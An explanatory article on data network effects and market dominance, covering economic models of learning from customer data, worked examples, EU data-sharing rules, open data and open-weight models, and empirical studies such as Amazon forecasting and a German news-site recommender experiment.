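# Data network effects and monopoly: do they lock in dominant firms, and can open data and open algorithms restore competition?

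## What is a data network effect?

A data network effect is a loop in which use of a product generates data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. It matters to competition policy because it may favor an incumbent, a firm already established in a market, over an entrant, a firm trying to get in. The incumbent has customers and therefore data. If the data make its product better, it wins more customers and more data, and the entrant falls further behind. At the extreme, the market tips, meaning that one dominant firm replaces several competing firms.

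Many policymakers and commentators assume that the loop works this way for the big technology platforms, and the European Union has written data-sharing duties into law. Whether such duties can restore competition depends on how strong the loop is and whether it is what holds rivals back.

The phrase "data network effect" came from business practitioners. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, prefer "data-enabled learning", because a firm can learn from its customers without any network effect arising. Companies learned from customers before the phrase existed, by running surveys or focus groups and using the findings in the next version of a product. This took months or years, as Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?*. With cloud software, a firm can change a product while people are using it and tailor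 the changes to each user.

### How the loop works

Google Maps is an example of a data network effect. Drivers who navigate with the app send Google their location data, which Google pools to work out how fast traffic is moving on each stretch of road. Drivers also need to know what traffic will be like on roads they will reach in 20 or 50 minutes, so Google keeps a record of past traffic. *Google Maps 101* (Lau 2020) gives the example of the 280 freeway in Northern California, where vehicles typically travel at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google uses machine learning to combine this record with live speeds into a forecast, which the app uses to choose a route and estimate the arrival time. Better forecasts make the app more useful, so more drivers use it and supply more location data.

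This is across-user learning, in which the firm pools data from all its users to improve the product for everyone. A first-time user of the app gets the full benefit of other drivers' data, so the improvement can attract new customers as well as keep existing ones.

Google's account supports the first half of this loop better than the second. Google's *Data foundation*, a page for software developers, ranks aggregated data from Maps users as the most critical source for its traffic models. It is plausible that drivers then choose Maps for its better forecasts, but Hagiu and Wright offer this as an illustration, without measuring it. Some of the quality also comes from sources other than drivers. Local governments supply speed limits, tolls and road closures, and by 2020 Google had reduced its errors in arrival times by improving its algorithm with a new type of neural network. Data can also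 become outdated. Lau describes how Google reset its models to favour data from the previous two to four weeks over older records when the lockdowns of early 2020 cut traffic by up to half.

The Nest thermostat, also a Google product, learns differently, from the temperatures its own household chooses. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, a help page for the older models, the device starts recording these temperatures on the first day and settles on a schedule after about a week. It then changes the schedule only when it detects a pattern of at least two similar adjustments. For instance, making the same change on a Monday and a Tuesday alters the schedule for every weekday. The current model also learns from the household's own adjustments, and Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* explains how an owner can erase what it has learned and start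 again.

Economists call this within-user learning. The firm uses data from one user's past use to improve the product for that user, with little or no benefit to others. This creates a switching cost, since a household that buys another brand has to teach the new device from scratch. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) links across-user learning to data network effects, and within-user learning to switching costs that compound over time. A person buying a first thermostat gains nothing from the habits of existing Nest owners, so an entrant can compete for that buyer on equal terms. Nest's switching cost is also small, since training a new thermostat takes about a week of turning the dial. Hagiu and Wright think this quick learning helps explain why Nest faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell.

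Some products learn in both ways. A search engine can use everyone's clicks to rank results and one person's history to adjust them.

### Three things that resemble it

Large firms often have lower costs per customer, which can be mistaken for a data advantage. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that an AI model is expensive to build but can then serve many people at very low marginal cost until computing capacity runs short. Manufacturers get a related benefit from learning-by-doing, in which experience makes each further unit cheaper to produce. Falling unit costs let a large firm charge less for the same product, whereas data-enabled learning improves the product, so customers are willing to pay more for it. This difference matters to regulators because giving a small rival the incumbent's data does not spread the rival's fixed costs over more customers.

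Economies of scope arise when a firm reuses data from one product in another. The size of the advantage depends on how well the old data fit the new task, and the fit can be poor. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI), a start-up that offered an automated assistant for arranging meetings by email. Google had Gmail, Google Calendar and its search records, but none of these showed how a person replies when a machine tries to negotiate a time. The start-up's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said of Google in 2015, "They actually have no data set, as in zero." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point about fit is sound.

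Data network effects are most often confused with ordinary network effects, in which users value the presence of other users directly. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and buyers go to a marketplace because the sellers are there. Sometimes the value depends on which people have joined. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) calls these local network effects and uses choice experiments with 19,923 US users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X to estimate them. Ordinary network effects don't require the firm to learn anything. Craigslist, the American classified-advertising site, had revenue of about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees and no ratings or reviews, and Hagiu describes it as a case of pure coordination.

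Customer reviews also create an ordinary network effect rather than a data network effect, although they look like data. A traveller who reads a hotel review on TripAdvisor learns directly from another traveller, and the site doesn't need to analyse the review.

Writers often merge data network effects with ordinary network effects. *AI and the Economy*, for example, treats the data loop as a way AI strengthens network effects. This is understandable for a company such as Amazon, which has both, but Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that it leads people to credit data with a strength that comes from the users. The difference matters a good deal to an entrant, because it can match an ordinary network effect only by winning the users themselves, all more or less at once, whereas it can try to match a data network effect by buying data, collecting them elsewhere or writing a better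 algorithm.

### What entrenchment would require

A 90% market share shows that a firm is ahead, but not why or for how long. The stronger claim that data entrench the firm requires that its lead lasts, that data create the barrier protecting that lead, and that rivals cannot get around the barrier by other means.

How long the lead lasts depends partly on how much a product improves when the firm has more data. If a modest amount provides most of the benefit, as with thermostats, an entrant soon comes close enough to compete. If uncommon cases matter, more data may keep improving the product for longer. In web search, these cases are queries that few people enter, so a search engine has few past clicks to learn from. In driver-assistance systems, the last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy can matter more than all the earlier gains. The lead also shrinks if data lose their relevance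 quickly.

Competitors can often get around the barrier in other ways. The Tokyo start-up Vaak acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software that spots shoplifters, and Hagiu and Wright observe that competitors could get similar footage fairly easily. Public data sets similarly lowered the barrier in speech recognition, where programs once needed long training on each speaker's voice. A rival can also copy an improvement that is visible in the finished product without seeing the data behind it. However, Hagiu and Wright see no good substitute for TikTok's records of what its users like to watch.

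It is easy to overlook whether a firm's data causes its dominance. Competitors have long struggled to dislodge Craigslist, but opening its data would probably change little, because buyers would still go where the sellers are.

Scholars disagree about how often all of these conditions hold. Hagiu and Wright argue that policymakers should worry less about lock-in from data than from ordinary network effects. An IESE Insight interview with the management scholar Harris Kyriakou, co-author of a paper on AI and data network effects, presents winner-takes-all conditions as more likely to arise. The answer depends heavily on the returns to data in a given market, so general reasoning cannot settle it.

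### Why it is possible to open data

Data are nonrival, meaning that many can use them at once without using them up. Most things that firms own are rival, in the way that if one person eats a kilogram of rice, nobody else can. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of the records from 10,000 cars that have each driven 10,000 miles. Any number of firms could train driving software on those records at the same time.

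Although data are nonrival, a firm can restrict access to its data by encrypting them, keeping them on its own servers and monitoring who copies them. Jones and Tonetti suggest that large data sets may be easier to guard than ideas, which spread as engineers change jobs. They note that the general methods of machine learning are public, while each maker of self-driving cars gathers its own driving data and keeps them private. An incumbent may prefer to keep its data secret even when sharing would benefit society, because it fears that a buyer of the data will displace it.

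Together these two properties make opening data an unusual remedy. A regulator who gives a competitor half of an incumbent's factories takes them away from the incumbent. One who gives the competitor a copy of the data leaves the incumbent with everything it had except exclusivity. (That exclusivity may have been worth a lot, and may have been the reason for collecting the data.)

### Degrees of openness

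Open data are data that anyone may use and republish, free or at the cost of supplying them. Open Knowledge's *The Open Definition* allows publishers to set only conditions that preserve the data's provenance and openness. Bus timetables and company registers are typical candidates. Search engine click records are much less suitable because they can reveal what individuals searched for.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes three levels of data access in *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*. Open data is the most open level. The second is access on terms that do not depend on who the user is, possibly for a fee. The third and most restrictive is conditioned access, where the holder may limit who gets the data and what they do with them.

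Mandated data sharing is a legal duty on a firm to give certain others access to its data, usually under conditions. The main example is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give other search engines, on request, its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. The gatekeeper may charge for access, but its terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it must anonymise personal data. Universities and newspapers cannot claim access under this article. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Alphabet, Google's parent company, must do to comply.

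Clicks are valuable to a search engine because they suggest which results people found useful. Researchers often measure relevance by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result.

Portability, the transfer of data at a customer's request, is narrower in another way, because it covers only the customers who ask. Under Article 6(9) of the same law, users can require a gatekeeper to transfer their data to another company, free of charge and continuously if they wish. Article 6(10) gives business users access to the data that they and their customers generate on the platform, though personal data require the customers' consent. Portability suits within-user learning, since a person can take their history to a new provider. It is a slow way to overcome across-user learning, because a rival to Google Maps would need a great many drivers to request transfers before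 it could forecast a city's traffic.

A 2019 OECD report used "data sharing" only for voluntary provision, but competition lawyers now also use it for sharing required by law, so it helps to call the latter "mandated" data sharing.

### What "open algorithm" can mean

An open algorithm is published code, model weights or decision rules that outsiders may inspect or reuse. These give an outsider quite different things.

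Published code may be all a competitor needs to copy a conventional program, but it may be of limited use for copying a machine-learning system, because the code sets out how the system learns and the data determine what it has learned.

The results of that learning are stored in the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Others can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, usually without getting its training data. A rival that downloads them gets some of the value of data it has never seen. For this reason, the OECD treats certain AI models as a complex form of data in their own right. "Open source" is a stricter label. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does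 not require the training data themselves, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

Public registers of decision rules help residents and journalists question how a city makes decisions, but a competitor cannot get a working program, or the data to train one, from a description alone. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use, held 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, including 69 from Amsterdam, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Coverage is patchy. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), complained that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and called for registration to become compulsory for government bodies.

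## When does learning from customers lock in the leader?

An incumbent with more data often has the better product today, but an entrant can sell cheaply, learn from the customers it wins and recover its losses later. Economists have modelled when this strategy is profitable, with different results. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the firm that can create more value over the long run takes the market, even if it starts behind. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) conclude instead, in *Competing with Big Data*, that one firm almost always ends up dominant, better entrants may stay out, and innovation nearly stops.

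### Competing on price while learning

In a 2020 model, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2023, Hagiu and Wright consider an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over infinitely many periods. Each product's value to a customer has two parts. The standalone value, s, is what the product would be worth without any learning from customers. The learning function, f, is the value the firm has added by learning from past sales. It rises as the firm sells in more periods and eventually levels off.

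How much each part matters varies a lot between products. A smart TV can collect plenty of data on what people watch, but Hagiu and Wright point out that buyers care much more about picture quality and screen size than about recommendations. So s matters far more than f, and a lead in data does very little to protect the incumbent.

The baseline model has only across-user learning. It assumes that customers have identical tastes, so in each period they all buy from whichever firm offers the most value after subtracting the price. One firm therefore always has the whole market, so the model can show which firm wins but not whether two firms could share it.

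While a firm is still learning from its customers, each sale improves its product for the next period and denies its rival the same improvement. The firm is therefore willing to price below cost by up to the difference between its future profits if it wins the current period and if it loses.

Because the losses come first, the outcome depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a firm gives today to a dollar it will receive one period later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next period counts as 90 cents and a dollar in the period after that as 81 cents. The entrant wins if

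s(entrant) − s(incumbent) ≥ (1 − δ) × [L(incumbent) − L(entrant)]

Here L is the discounted sum of the learning value a firm would provide if it served every customer from now on. Multiplying by 1 − δ converts the difference between the two firms' sums into a constant amount per period. The entrant wins if its future stream of value, both standalone and learned, is worth at least as much as the incumbent's. The incumbent's larger stock of data matters only through its effect on these streams.

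In this model, the firm that wins the first period, which may be the entrant, also wins every later one, because learning from each sale widens its lead or narrows its deficit.

### A worked example

Suppose the two products have equal standalone values. The incumbent has finished learning, and its learning is worth 10 in every period. The entrant has no data yet, but its learning would be worth 6 after one period of sales and 12 after two.

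| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's learning value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Entrant's learning value | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Entrant's winning price (δ = 0.9) | 10 below cost | 4 below cost | 2 above cost |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the incumbent's stream is worth 100. The entrant's is worth 5.4 for the second period plus 97.2 for all later periods, or 102.6, so the entrant wins. The incumbent's best offer is to sell at cost, and the entrant has to match that offer while its product is still worse. The entrant therefore loses 10 in the first period and 4 in the second, then earns 2 in every later period. The present value of its profit is 2.6, equal to the gap between the two streams.

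At a discount factor of 0.8, the incumbent's stream is worth 50 and the entrant's 43.2, so the entrant loses. The outcome changes at a discount factor of about 0.884, with the same products and learning curves, because later gains count for more.

In practice, the discount factor reflects both the cost of capital and the speed of learning. An entrant with a discount factor of 0.9 per year wins if each step takes one year but loses if each takes two, because its discount factor per step falls to 0.81. A slow learner with patient investors may be in the same position as a fast learner whose investors want their money back soon.

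Even when the entrant loses, it restrains the incumbent's price. At a discount factor of 0.8, the entrant would sell at 3.2 below cost in the first period for the chance to move up its learning curve. That discount is too small to win, since the entrant's product is worth 10 less than the incumbent's, but it limits the incumbent to charging 6.8 above cost instead of 10.

The entrant has a chance in this example because its learning has a higher ceiling. If its learning also levelled off at 10, its stream would be worth less than the incumbent's at any discount factor, and it would need a better standalone product to win, though perhaps only slightly better. If its learning went from 0 to 6 to 10, a standalone advantage of 1.36 per period would be enough at a discount factor of 0.9, even though it starts 10 behind. Such a small advantage is enough because the entrant's learning catches up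 after two periods.

The barrier is much higher if learning never levels off. Suppose that every period of sales adds 2 to either firm's product and that the incumbent is five periods ahead. The initial gap is again 10, but the entrant never closes it as long as both products keep improving at the same rate. However patient the entrant is, it needs a standalone advantage of the full 10. Two incumbents with the same lead today can therefore be protected to very different degrees.

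### Better algorithms and higher ceilings

An entrant might have a higher ceiling because its algorithm gets more out of each piece of data. *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025) models a firm that predicts something about its customers, such as which product they will like. The firm's accuracy depends on how many past records it has and on how much of the variation between customers its method could explain with unlimited data.

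Suppose an incumbent has 1,000 records and a method that could explain at most 10% of the variation, while an entrant has 100 records and a method that could explain at most 20%. By Colla Rizzi's formula, the incumbent's data reduce its squared prediction error by about 9.9%, and the entrant's reduce its error by about 19.2%. The entrant predicts better with a tenth of the data because the incumbent has nearly reached the limit of its method.

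Colla Rizzi finds that data and algorithms are complements when both are scarce and substitutes once both are plentiful. When they are scarce, a better algorithm makes each extra record more valuable, so a lead in data may protect an incumbent most in the early years of a technology. The result comes from a statistical model with only one explanatory variable, so its direction is more useful than the numbers.

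An incumbent can also copy a better algorithm. Prüfer and Schottmüller observe that hiring a rival's best developers does not give a firm the rival's user data. But an incumbent that hires an entrant's developers, or buys the entrant, can combine the new method with the data it already has. The entrant's potential to offer a better product helps it only if that advantage lasts long enough to recover its early losses.

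General progress in machine learning does not necessarily favour entrants. Some products need a minimum amount of data before learning improves them at all. Hagiu and Wright show that if two firms have the same learning curve and neither has reached that minimum, lowering the minimum helps the firm that is ahead, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both firms are past the minimum, reducing the data they need to finish learning helps the firm that is behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its lead.

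### Efficient, but for whom?

In the baseline model, the market outcome is efficient, meaning that the firm that creates more total value for customers and firms together wins. A firm can subsidise customers only out of the profits it expects later, and the firm that would create more value can afford the better offer. A leader that is still learning may therefore price below cost even in a market that works well, and so may its rival. Low prices alone are poor evidence that a firm is trying to exclude competitors.

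This result depends on firms being able to set prices. If both products had to be free, customers would choose the better one today, and nobody would take future learning into account. The entrant in the worked example would then lose at any discount factor, because in the first period it offers 0 against the incumbent's 10. In web search and other services that people are used to getting for free, an entrant would have to pay its users, or attract them with something else they value, to achieve what a price cut achieves in the model.

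The endless time horizon also matters. When Hagiu and Wright limit the competition to a fixed number of periods, the outcome with across-user learning is generally no longer efficient, and the incumbent wins too often if both firms have the same flattening learning curve.

Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that customers benefit. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, customers end up with a product whose learning is worth 12 but pay 2 above cost for it, which leaves them exactly as well off as if they had bought the incumbent's product at cost. The winner only has to match the loser's best offer, so it keeps the gains from its own further learning. Customers can even lose from that learning, because a rival that falls further behind offers smaller subsidies. Hagiu and Wright expect customers would get some of the gains under a more general form of competition.

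Within-user learning leads to the same condition for winning, but the winner earns less. Customers who look ahead know that switching will become harder as the product adapts to them, so they demand a lower price at the start. Customers who do not look ahead miss out on this discount, and they probably include many buyers of thermostats and music subscriptions.

### When expectations protect the worse firm

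Customers in the baseline model don't need to guess what other customers will do. They do if the product improves while people are using it, as cloud software often does, because the value of joining then depends on how many others join at the same time.

The entrant lost in the worked example with a discount factor of 0.8. If it can now learn from its customers during the period in which they join, and they all join together, its learning is worth 6 in the first period and 12 in each later period. That stream is worth 54, against the incumbent's 50, so the entrant should win. But a customer who expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent also expects the entrant's product to have learned nothing. The entrant is then a period behind and its stream is again worth 43.2, so customers who each choose sensibly stay with the incumbent, even though it is the worse firm.

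The same problem can arise with products that people buy once and use for years, such as an operating system, because their future quality depends on who buys them later.

Lock-in can also arise when both products are free and people can switch at any time, provided that across-user and within-user learning combine. Someone who moves to a rival alone gives up the benefit of everyone else's data. Someone who tries the rival for a while, expecting others to stay, loses time they could have spent building a personal history with the main product. Each person therefore wants to start with the product they expect others to use.

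Hagiu and Wright calculate how large this barrier is when neither firm has any data and everyone expects the incumbent to win. Suppose pooled learning is worth 4 per period and a personal history is worth 3 after one period of use. At a discount factor of 0.9, the entrant's standalone product must be better than the incumbent's by 2.7, which is 0.9 times the smaller of the two values. If either kind of learning is worth nothing, the barrier disappears.

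Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from a real network effect in search, even though people can easily switch to Bing. Their logic is sound, but it depends on people choosing a search engine partly by predicting what others will choose, and it seems doubtful that many do so consciously. Habit might keep people with Google just as effectively, but that would be a different barrier that didn't depend on data.

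### When data make innovation cheaper

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a product improves automatically as the firm sells it. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's, the firm has to pay for every improvement, and data on users reduce the cost. A firm that wants to raise its quality by an amount x pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovating and α is the importance of data. If α is 0.5, the data term adds 0.05 per unit of improvement for a firm with 90% of the market and 0.45 for a firm with 10%. A unit of quality brings in only 0.5 of extra revenue in the same period while both firms have customers, so the small firm has little reason to invest unless the improvement also pays off later.

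The two firms take turns investing. Prices are fixed, and each firm's revenue is proportional to its market share, as it might be for a free service that sells advertising. Customers differ in their tastes, so two firms of similar quality can share the market. Quality has no upper limit.

In this model, a small lead tends to grow because the larger firm can innovate more cheaply. Its quality advantage increases, which brings it more users and lowers its innovation costs further. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the range of initial quality gaps at which both firms keep some customers throughout shrinks exponentially as the time horizon lengthens. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, their formula implies that, of the initial gaps at which both firms have customers, at most 11% let both keep some throughout 20 periods, and at most about 1% throughout 40.

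Once the market has tipped, both firms innovate very little. The smaller firm gives up trying to improve its product because it knows that its rival can match any improvement at lower cost. The leader knows this too, so it also spends little on innovation. It continues to collect data, but the data now serve mainly to deter the smaller firm from trying again.

Some entrants with better technology will stay out for the same reason. An entrant that is no better at innovating than the incumbent needs more than half the market immediately after its first investment, or the market will tip against it. A superior entrant can succeed with less, but Prüfer and Schottmüller think its advantage must be substantial. This is the sharpest contrast with Hagiu and Wright's baseline, in which any entrant that would create more value wins.

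Part of the collapse in innovation comes from the assumption of fixed prices. A monopolist that already has every customer and cannot charge more gains nothing from a better product. Real dominant firms keep investing, and Prüfer and Schottmüller try to account for this in a version of the model where quality decays unless a firm maintains it. The leader then keeps innovating at a low level. Their proof of tipping still holds, but only if quality decays by less than about 12% per period, for the same values of α and γ.

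Dominance can also spread from one market to another. A firm can use data from its home market to reduce the cost of innovating elsewhere. Prüfer and Schottmüller show that such a firm will enter the second market once it is dominant enough in the first, provided entry is not too expensive. They call this a domino effect and give the example of Google Maps, which could draw on the many geographical queries that people had typed into Google's search engine. But the earlier example of x.ai, the scheduling assistant for which Google's email and calendar data were of little use, suggests that data from one market does not always help in another.

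Forced data sharing removes what drives tipping in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, but in Hagiu and Wright's model it can weaken price competition before the data is shared.

### Growth across an industry

In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, Farboodi and colleagues (2019) study how data affect the growth of many firms at once. As Hagiu and Wright describe the model, firms use data to choose better production techniques and take the market price as given, so none tries to undercut a particular rival. Large firms generate more data, which helps them grow further, but a small firm that uses data well can overtake a more traditional incumbent if it can finance its early losses.

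That condition resembles the one in the worked example, even though the model has no price war. A lead in data is less secure when entrants can raise money on the strength of what they will learn later. Without that funding, an incumbent may keep its position against a firm that would eventually have done better.

### When data make a firm compete harder

All three models so far assume that firms use data to improve a product or make it more cheaply. Firms also use data to set personalized prices and sell advertising, which can affect competition differently. De Cornière and Taylor (2024) compare these uses in *Data and Competition* by asking whether better data lead a firm to offer its customers a better or worse deal.

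They separate two effects of data. The mark-up effect is that data increase the revenue a firm earns from each customer, so it competes harder to attract customers. The surplus-extraction effect is that data can change how profitable it is for a firm to take value from its existing customers, which can strengthen or counteract the mark-up effect.

When a firm uses data to improve its product, only the mark-up effect operates, because the firm could already take value from customers by raising its price. Better data therefore lead it to offer customers more value. The result is similar for insurance, under common assumptions about how people view risk. A tracking device can show that a driver was careful, so the insurer can cover more of a loss without encouraging recklessness.

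Personal pricing is less benign. Suppose a supermarket learns from its loyalty card what a shopper would pay for certain products. It can keep its list prices high and send the shopper coupons for the products they wouldn't otherwise buy. It then loses fewer sales by keeping list prices high, so better data may lead it to offer shoppers less overall.

If better data raise the price of every advertising slot by the same amount, the effect on users depends on how the platform gets them to see more advertisements. Users are worse off if they dislike advertisements and the platform simply adds more, but they benefit if it has to improve its content to keep them watching for longer.

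These results describe what a firm offers with the data it has, and they don't rule out entrenchment. A firm that uses data to improve its offer will attract more customers and collect more data, so a use of data that benefits customers today may also build the leader's dominance. If data lead a firm to offer less, rivals should find it easier to win its customers. A regulator who looks only for harm to current customers could therefore miss the markets where this feedback loop is strongest.

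### Choosing between the models

In both main models, one firm usually ends up dominant, so a high market share is not evidence for one model over the other. The models differ in whether a better entrant can displace the leader and whether the leader keeps improving its product.

Prüfer and Schottmüller attribute much of the difference between their result and those of older learning models to their assumption that quality has no upper limit. If quality had a limit, and some customers always preferred the smaller firm, the smaller firm would catch up as the leader ran out of improvements. This explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, because Hagiu and Wright's efficiency result also holds when learning never levels off, although the leader's advantage is then larger.

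Pricing probably accounts for much of the rest. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant can sell below cost to attract customers and learn from them. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's, the entrant cannot cut its price, so it has to attract users by improving its product, and its lack of data makes that expensive. A subscription service with wealthy investors is closer to the first case, while a free service is closer to the second unless the entrant can pay people to use it.

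The most useful thing to measure is how much a product still improves when a firm as large as the incumbent gets more data. The measure should be value to users, because technical accuracy can mislead when the last small gains matter most, as in driver assistance. The entrant's learning curve needs measuring too, because its algorithm may have a different maximum quality.

Prüfer and Schottmüller's model depends on how the cost of making a given improvement varies with a firm's data, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to verify this relationship in different industries. Evidence that a leader cut its research after its rivals weakened would support their account, although a leader might also cut back because few useful improvements remained.

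An entrant's prospects depend on how long it would take to learn, how much money it would lose in the meantime and whether anyone would finance those losses. Customers' expectations about whether others will switch are harder to observe. Researchers could ask customers whether they would switch if they knew that others were switching too, but the answers might not match what customers would do.

The learning curve is probably the easiest of these to measure, because a firm can retrain its system on part of its data and see how much worse the product becomes.

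## How fast do the gains from more data shrink?

When a firm trains a prediction system on larger and larger samples of its data, the error usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple formula often fits the pattern:

error = a + b·n^(−α)

Here n is the number of records. The first term, a, is the error that would remain however many records of this kind the firm collected, because some of what people do can't be predicted from them. The second term is the reducible error, whose size depends on b and which falls at a speed that depends on α.

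The gains shrink because the system learns the common patterns from early records, and later records mostly repeat them. When a statistician estimates a simple average from independent observations, α is 0.5, so four times the data halves the error. Harder predictions often have a lower α.

Ten times the data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3, this halves the reducible error. If α is 0.1, it cuts the reducible error by only about a fifth, and halving that error takes about a thousand times the data. Suppose a is 5% and a firm with one million records has a further 10 percentage points of reducible error.

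| Records | Total error, α = 0.3 | Total error, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 million | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 100 million | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 1 billion | 6.3% | 10.0% |

An entrant with a tenth of the incumbent's data trails by 5 points on the faster curve and by about 2 on the slower one if it has one million records. If it has 100 million, it trails by about 1.3 points on either curve. Gains on the slower curve start smaller but take much longer to run out, so a low α doesn't necessarily mean that a lead in data is harmless.

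The average also hides rare cases, such as search queries that few people enter. If something happens once in a million records, a firm with ten million records has about ten examples of it and a firm with one million has about one. More data would still quickly reduce both firms' error on that case, even if their average error has nearly stopped falling.

### More customers or longer histories?

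A large firm has records on more customers and products than a small one, but it hasn't necessarily observed each of them for longer. Patrick Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and his co-authors compared how these two kinds of data affected Amazon's sales forecasts in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018). They tested whether the weekly forecast for a product improved when Amazon sold more products in the same category, and whether it improved when Amazon had sold that product for longer.

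Longer sales histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing gains, but adding more products made almost no difference in most categories. This may be because, in statistical theory, the error falls roughly in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T the number of weeks. For a retailer with 10,000 products and 25 weeks of sales, ten times as many products would cut that sum by about 3%, while four times as many weeks would nearly halve it.

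This is fairly good news for entrants, because histories grow at the same rate for every firm, and a product launched today has no history at any retailer. But the study measures only prediction quality, not whether better forecasts won Amazon any customers. Bajari and his co-authors cautioned that they may not have found "the true causal effect of having access to longer histories". Products that stay on sale for years may simply be easier to forecast.

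*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) measured how users behaved in an experiment on a large German news site, which compared a human editor with a recommendation algorithm between December 2017 and May 2018. Each time a reader opened the homepage, the site randomly showed either the editor's or the algorithm's choice of article in the fourth position. The algorithm could pick from about 80 articles, based on the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time.

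Across all visits, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. When the researchers compared each reader's visits only with that reader's other visits, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks. The results probably differ because many people visited only once, and the algorithm had no personal data on them.

The editor did better for readers with up to three earlier visits. After that the algorithm did better, and for readers with 50 visits its choices got 18.5% more clicks. Further visits added little. Someone who reads the news daily makes 50 visits in under two months, so a rival site could learn about a new reader fairly quickly if the reader accepted worse recommendations in the meantime. The rival could also let an editor choose until it had enough data. In the published version of the study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best combination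 of editor and algorithm would increase clicks by up to 13%.

Most of this gain comes from within-user learning. To look for across-user learning, Claussen and colleagues studied readers' first six visits, when the algorithm still relied heavily on other people's clicks. They used the fact that the site's daily audience varied from about 430,000 to 750,000 visitors. After busier days, recommendations worked better for readers with typical tastes but no better for readers with unusual ones. Claussen and colleagues call this a local data network effect.

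They estimate that, for typical readers, a 1% larger audience increases engagement with the recommendations by 6.6%. This seems too large to hold for lasting growth, since 10% more visitors would then increase engagement by about two-thirds. The direction is more believable than the size, and it suggests that a small site for people with unusual tastes loses little by being small.

The experiment measured users' clicks, not competition. It did not track whether readers left for another news site when the recommendations got worse.

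### Old data and new events

A programming mistake during the news experiment showed how quickly data can lose their value. The code fixed the year as 2017, so for the first six days of January 2018 the algorithm received no new personal data and relied on records from December. It had been outperforming the editor, but during those days it did 11% worse. Readers with long histories were affected less, so the old records still had some value.

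When data age quickly, an incumbent loses the benefit of its head start but still benefits from its size. Claussen and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that barriers to entry are lower when a firm needs a constant flow of data and an incumbent cannot rely on what it has stored. Suppose that data are useful for one month and then worthless. After a month, an entrant is no worse off for having started late. But if the incumbent has ten times as many users, it still collects ten times as much data every month. On the curve with an α of 0.3, the entrant's reducible error stays at twice the incumbent's for as long as that ratio lasts.

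Past data helps less with new events than with rare cases that keep coming back. When German politics took a surprising turn in early 2018, or German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics, the algorithm did worse relative to the editor. A long record of past clicks helped little with a story that had just broken. For rare cases that recur, such as an unusual medical question, the firm with the most records has usually seen more examples.

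### What a new kind of data is worth

The formula applies when a firm collects more of the same kind of data. A different kind can reduce error that more of the old kind could not, and the gains from adding data then follow a new curve.

For example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can see whether someone clicks on a shoe advertisement on those platforms, but the purchase usually happens on the retailer's website. Many retailers therefore install a few lines of code, called a pixel, that report purchases to Meta. Meta uses these off-site data to predict who is likely to buy and shows them the advertisement.

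Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what advertisers would lose without such data. They ran experiments on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers. For a small part of each campaign's traffic, Meta showed the advertisement to people likely to click instead of people likely to buy. With both kinds of targeting, the researchers withheld the advertisement from some people at random to see how many would have bought anyway.

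Without the purchase data, the median cost of gaining an additional customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. Advertisers with small budgets lost considerably more effectiveness than those with large ones. The sample is unusually broad. According to the researchers' slides, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), it covered 161 countries, and 94% of notified advertisers did not opt out.

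Meta already had plenty of data on clicks, and it would probably not have learned much more about who buys by collecting more of it. A firm that gains little from more of the same data can still gain a lot from a new kind. It can also find new uses for that new data. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds and train AI* describes how Meta has begun to use off-site data to personalise people's feeds and inform its AI's responses.

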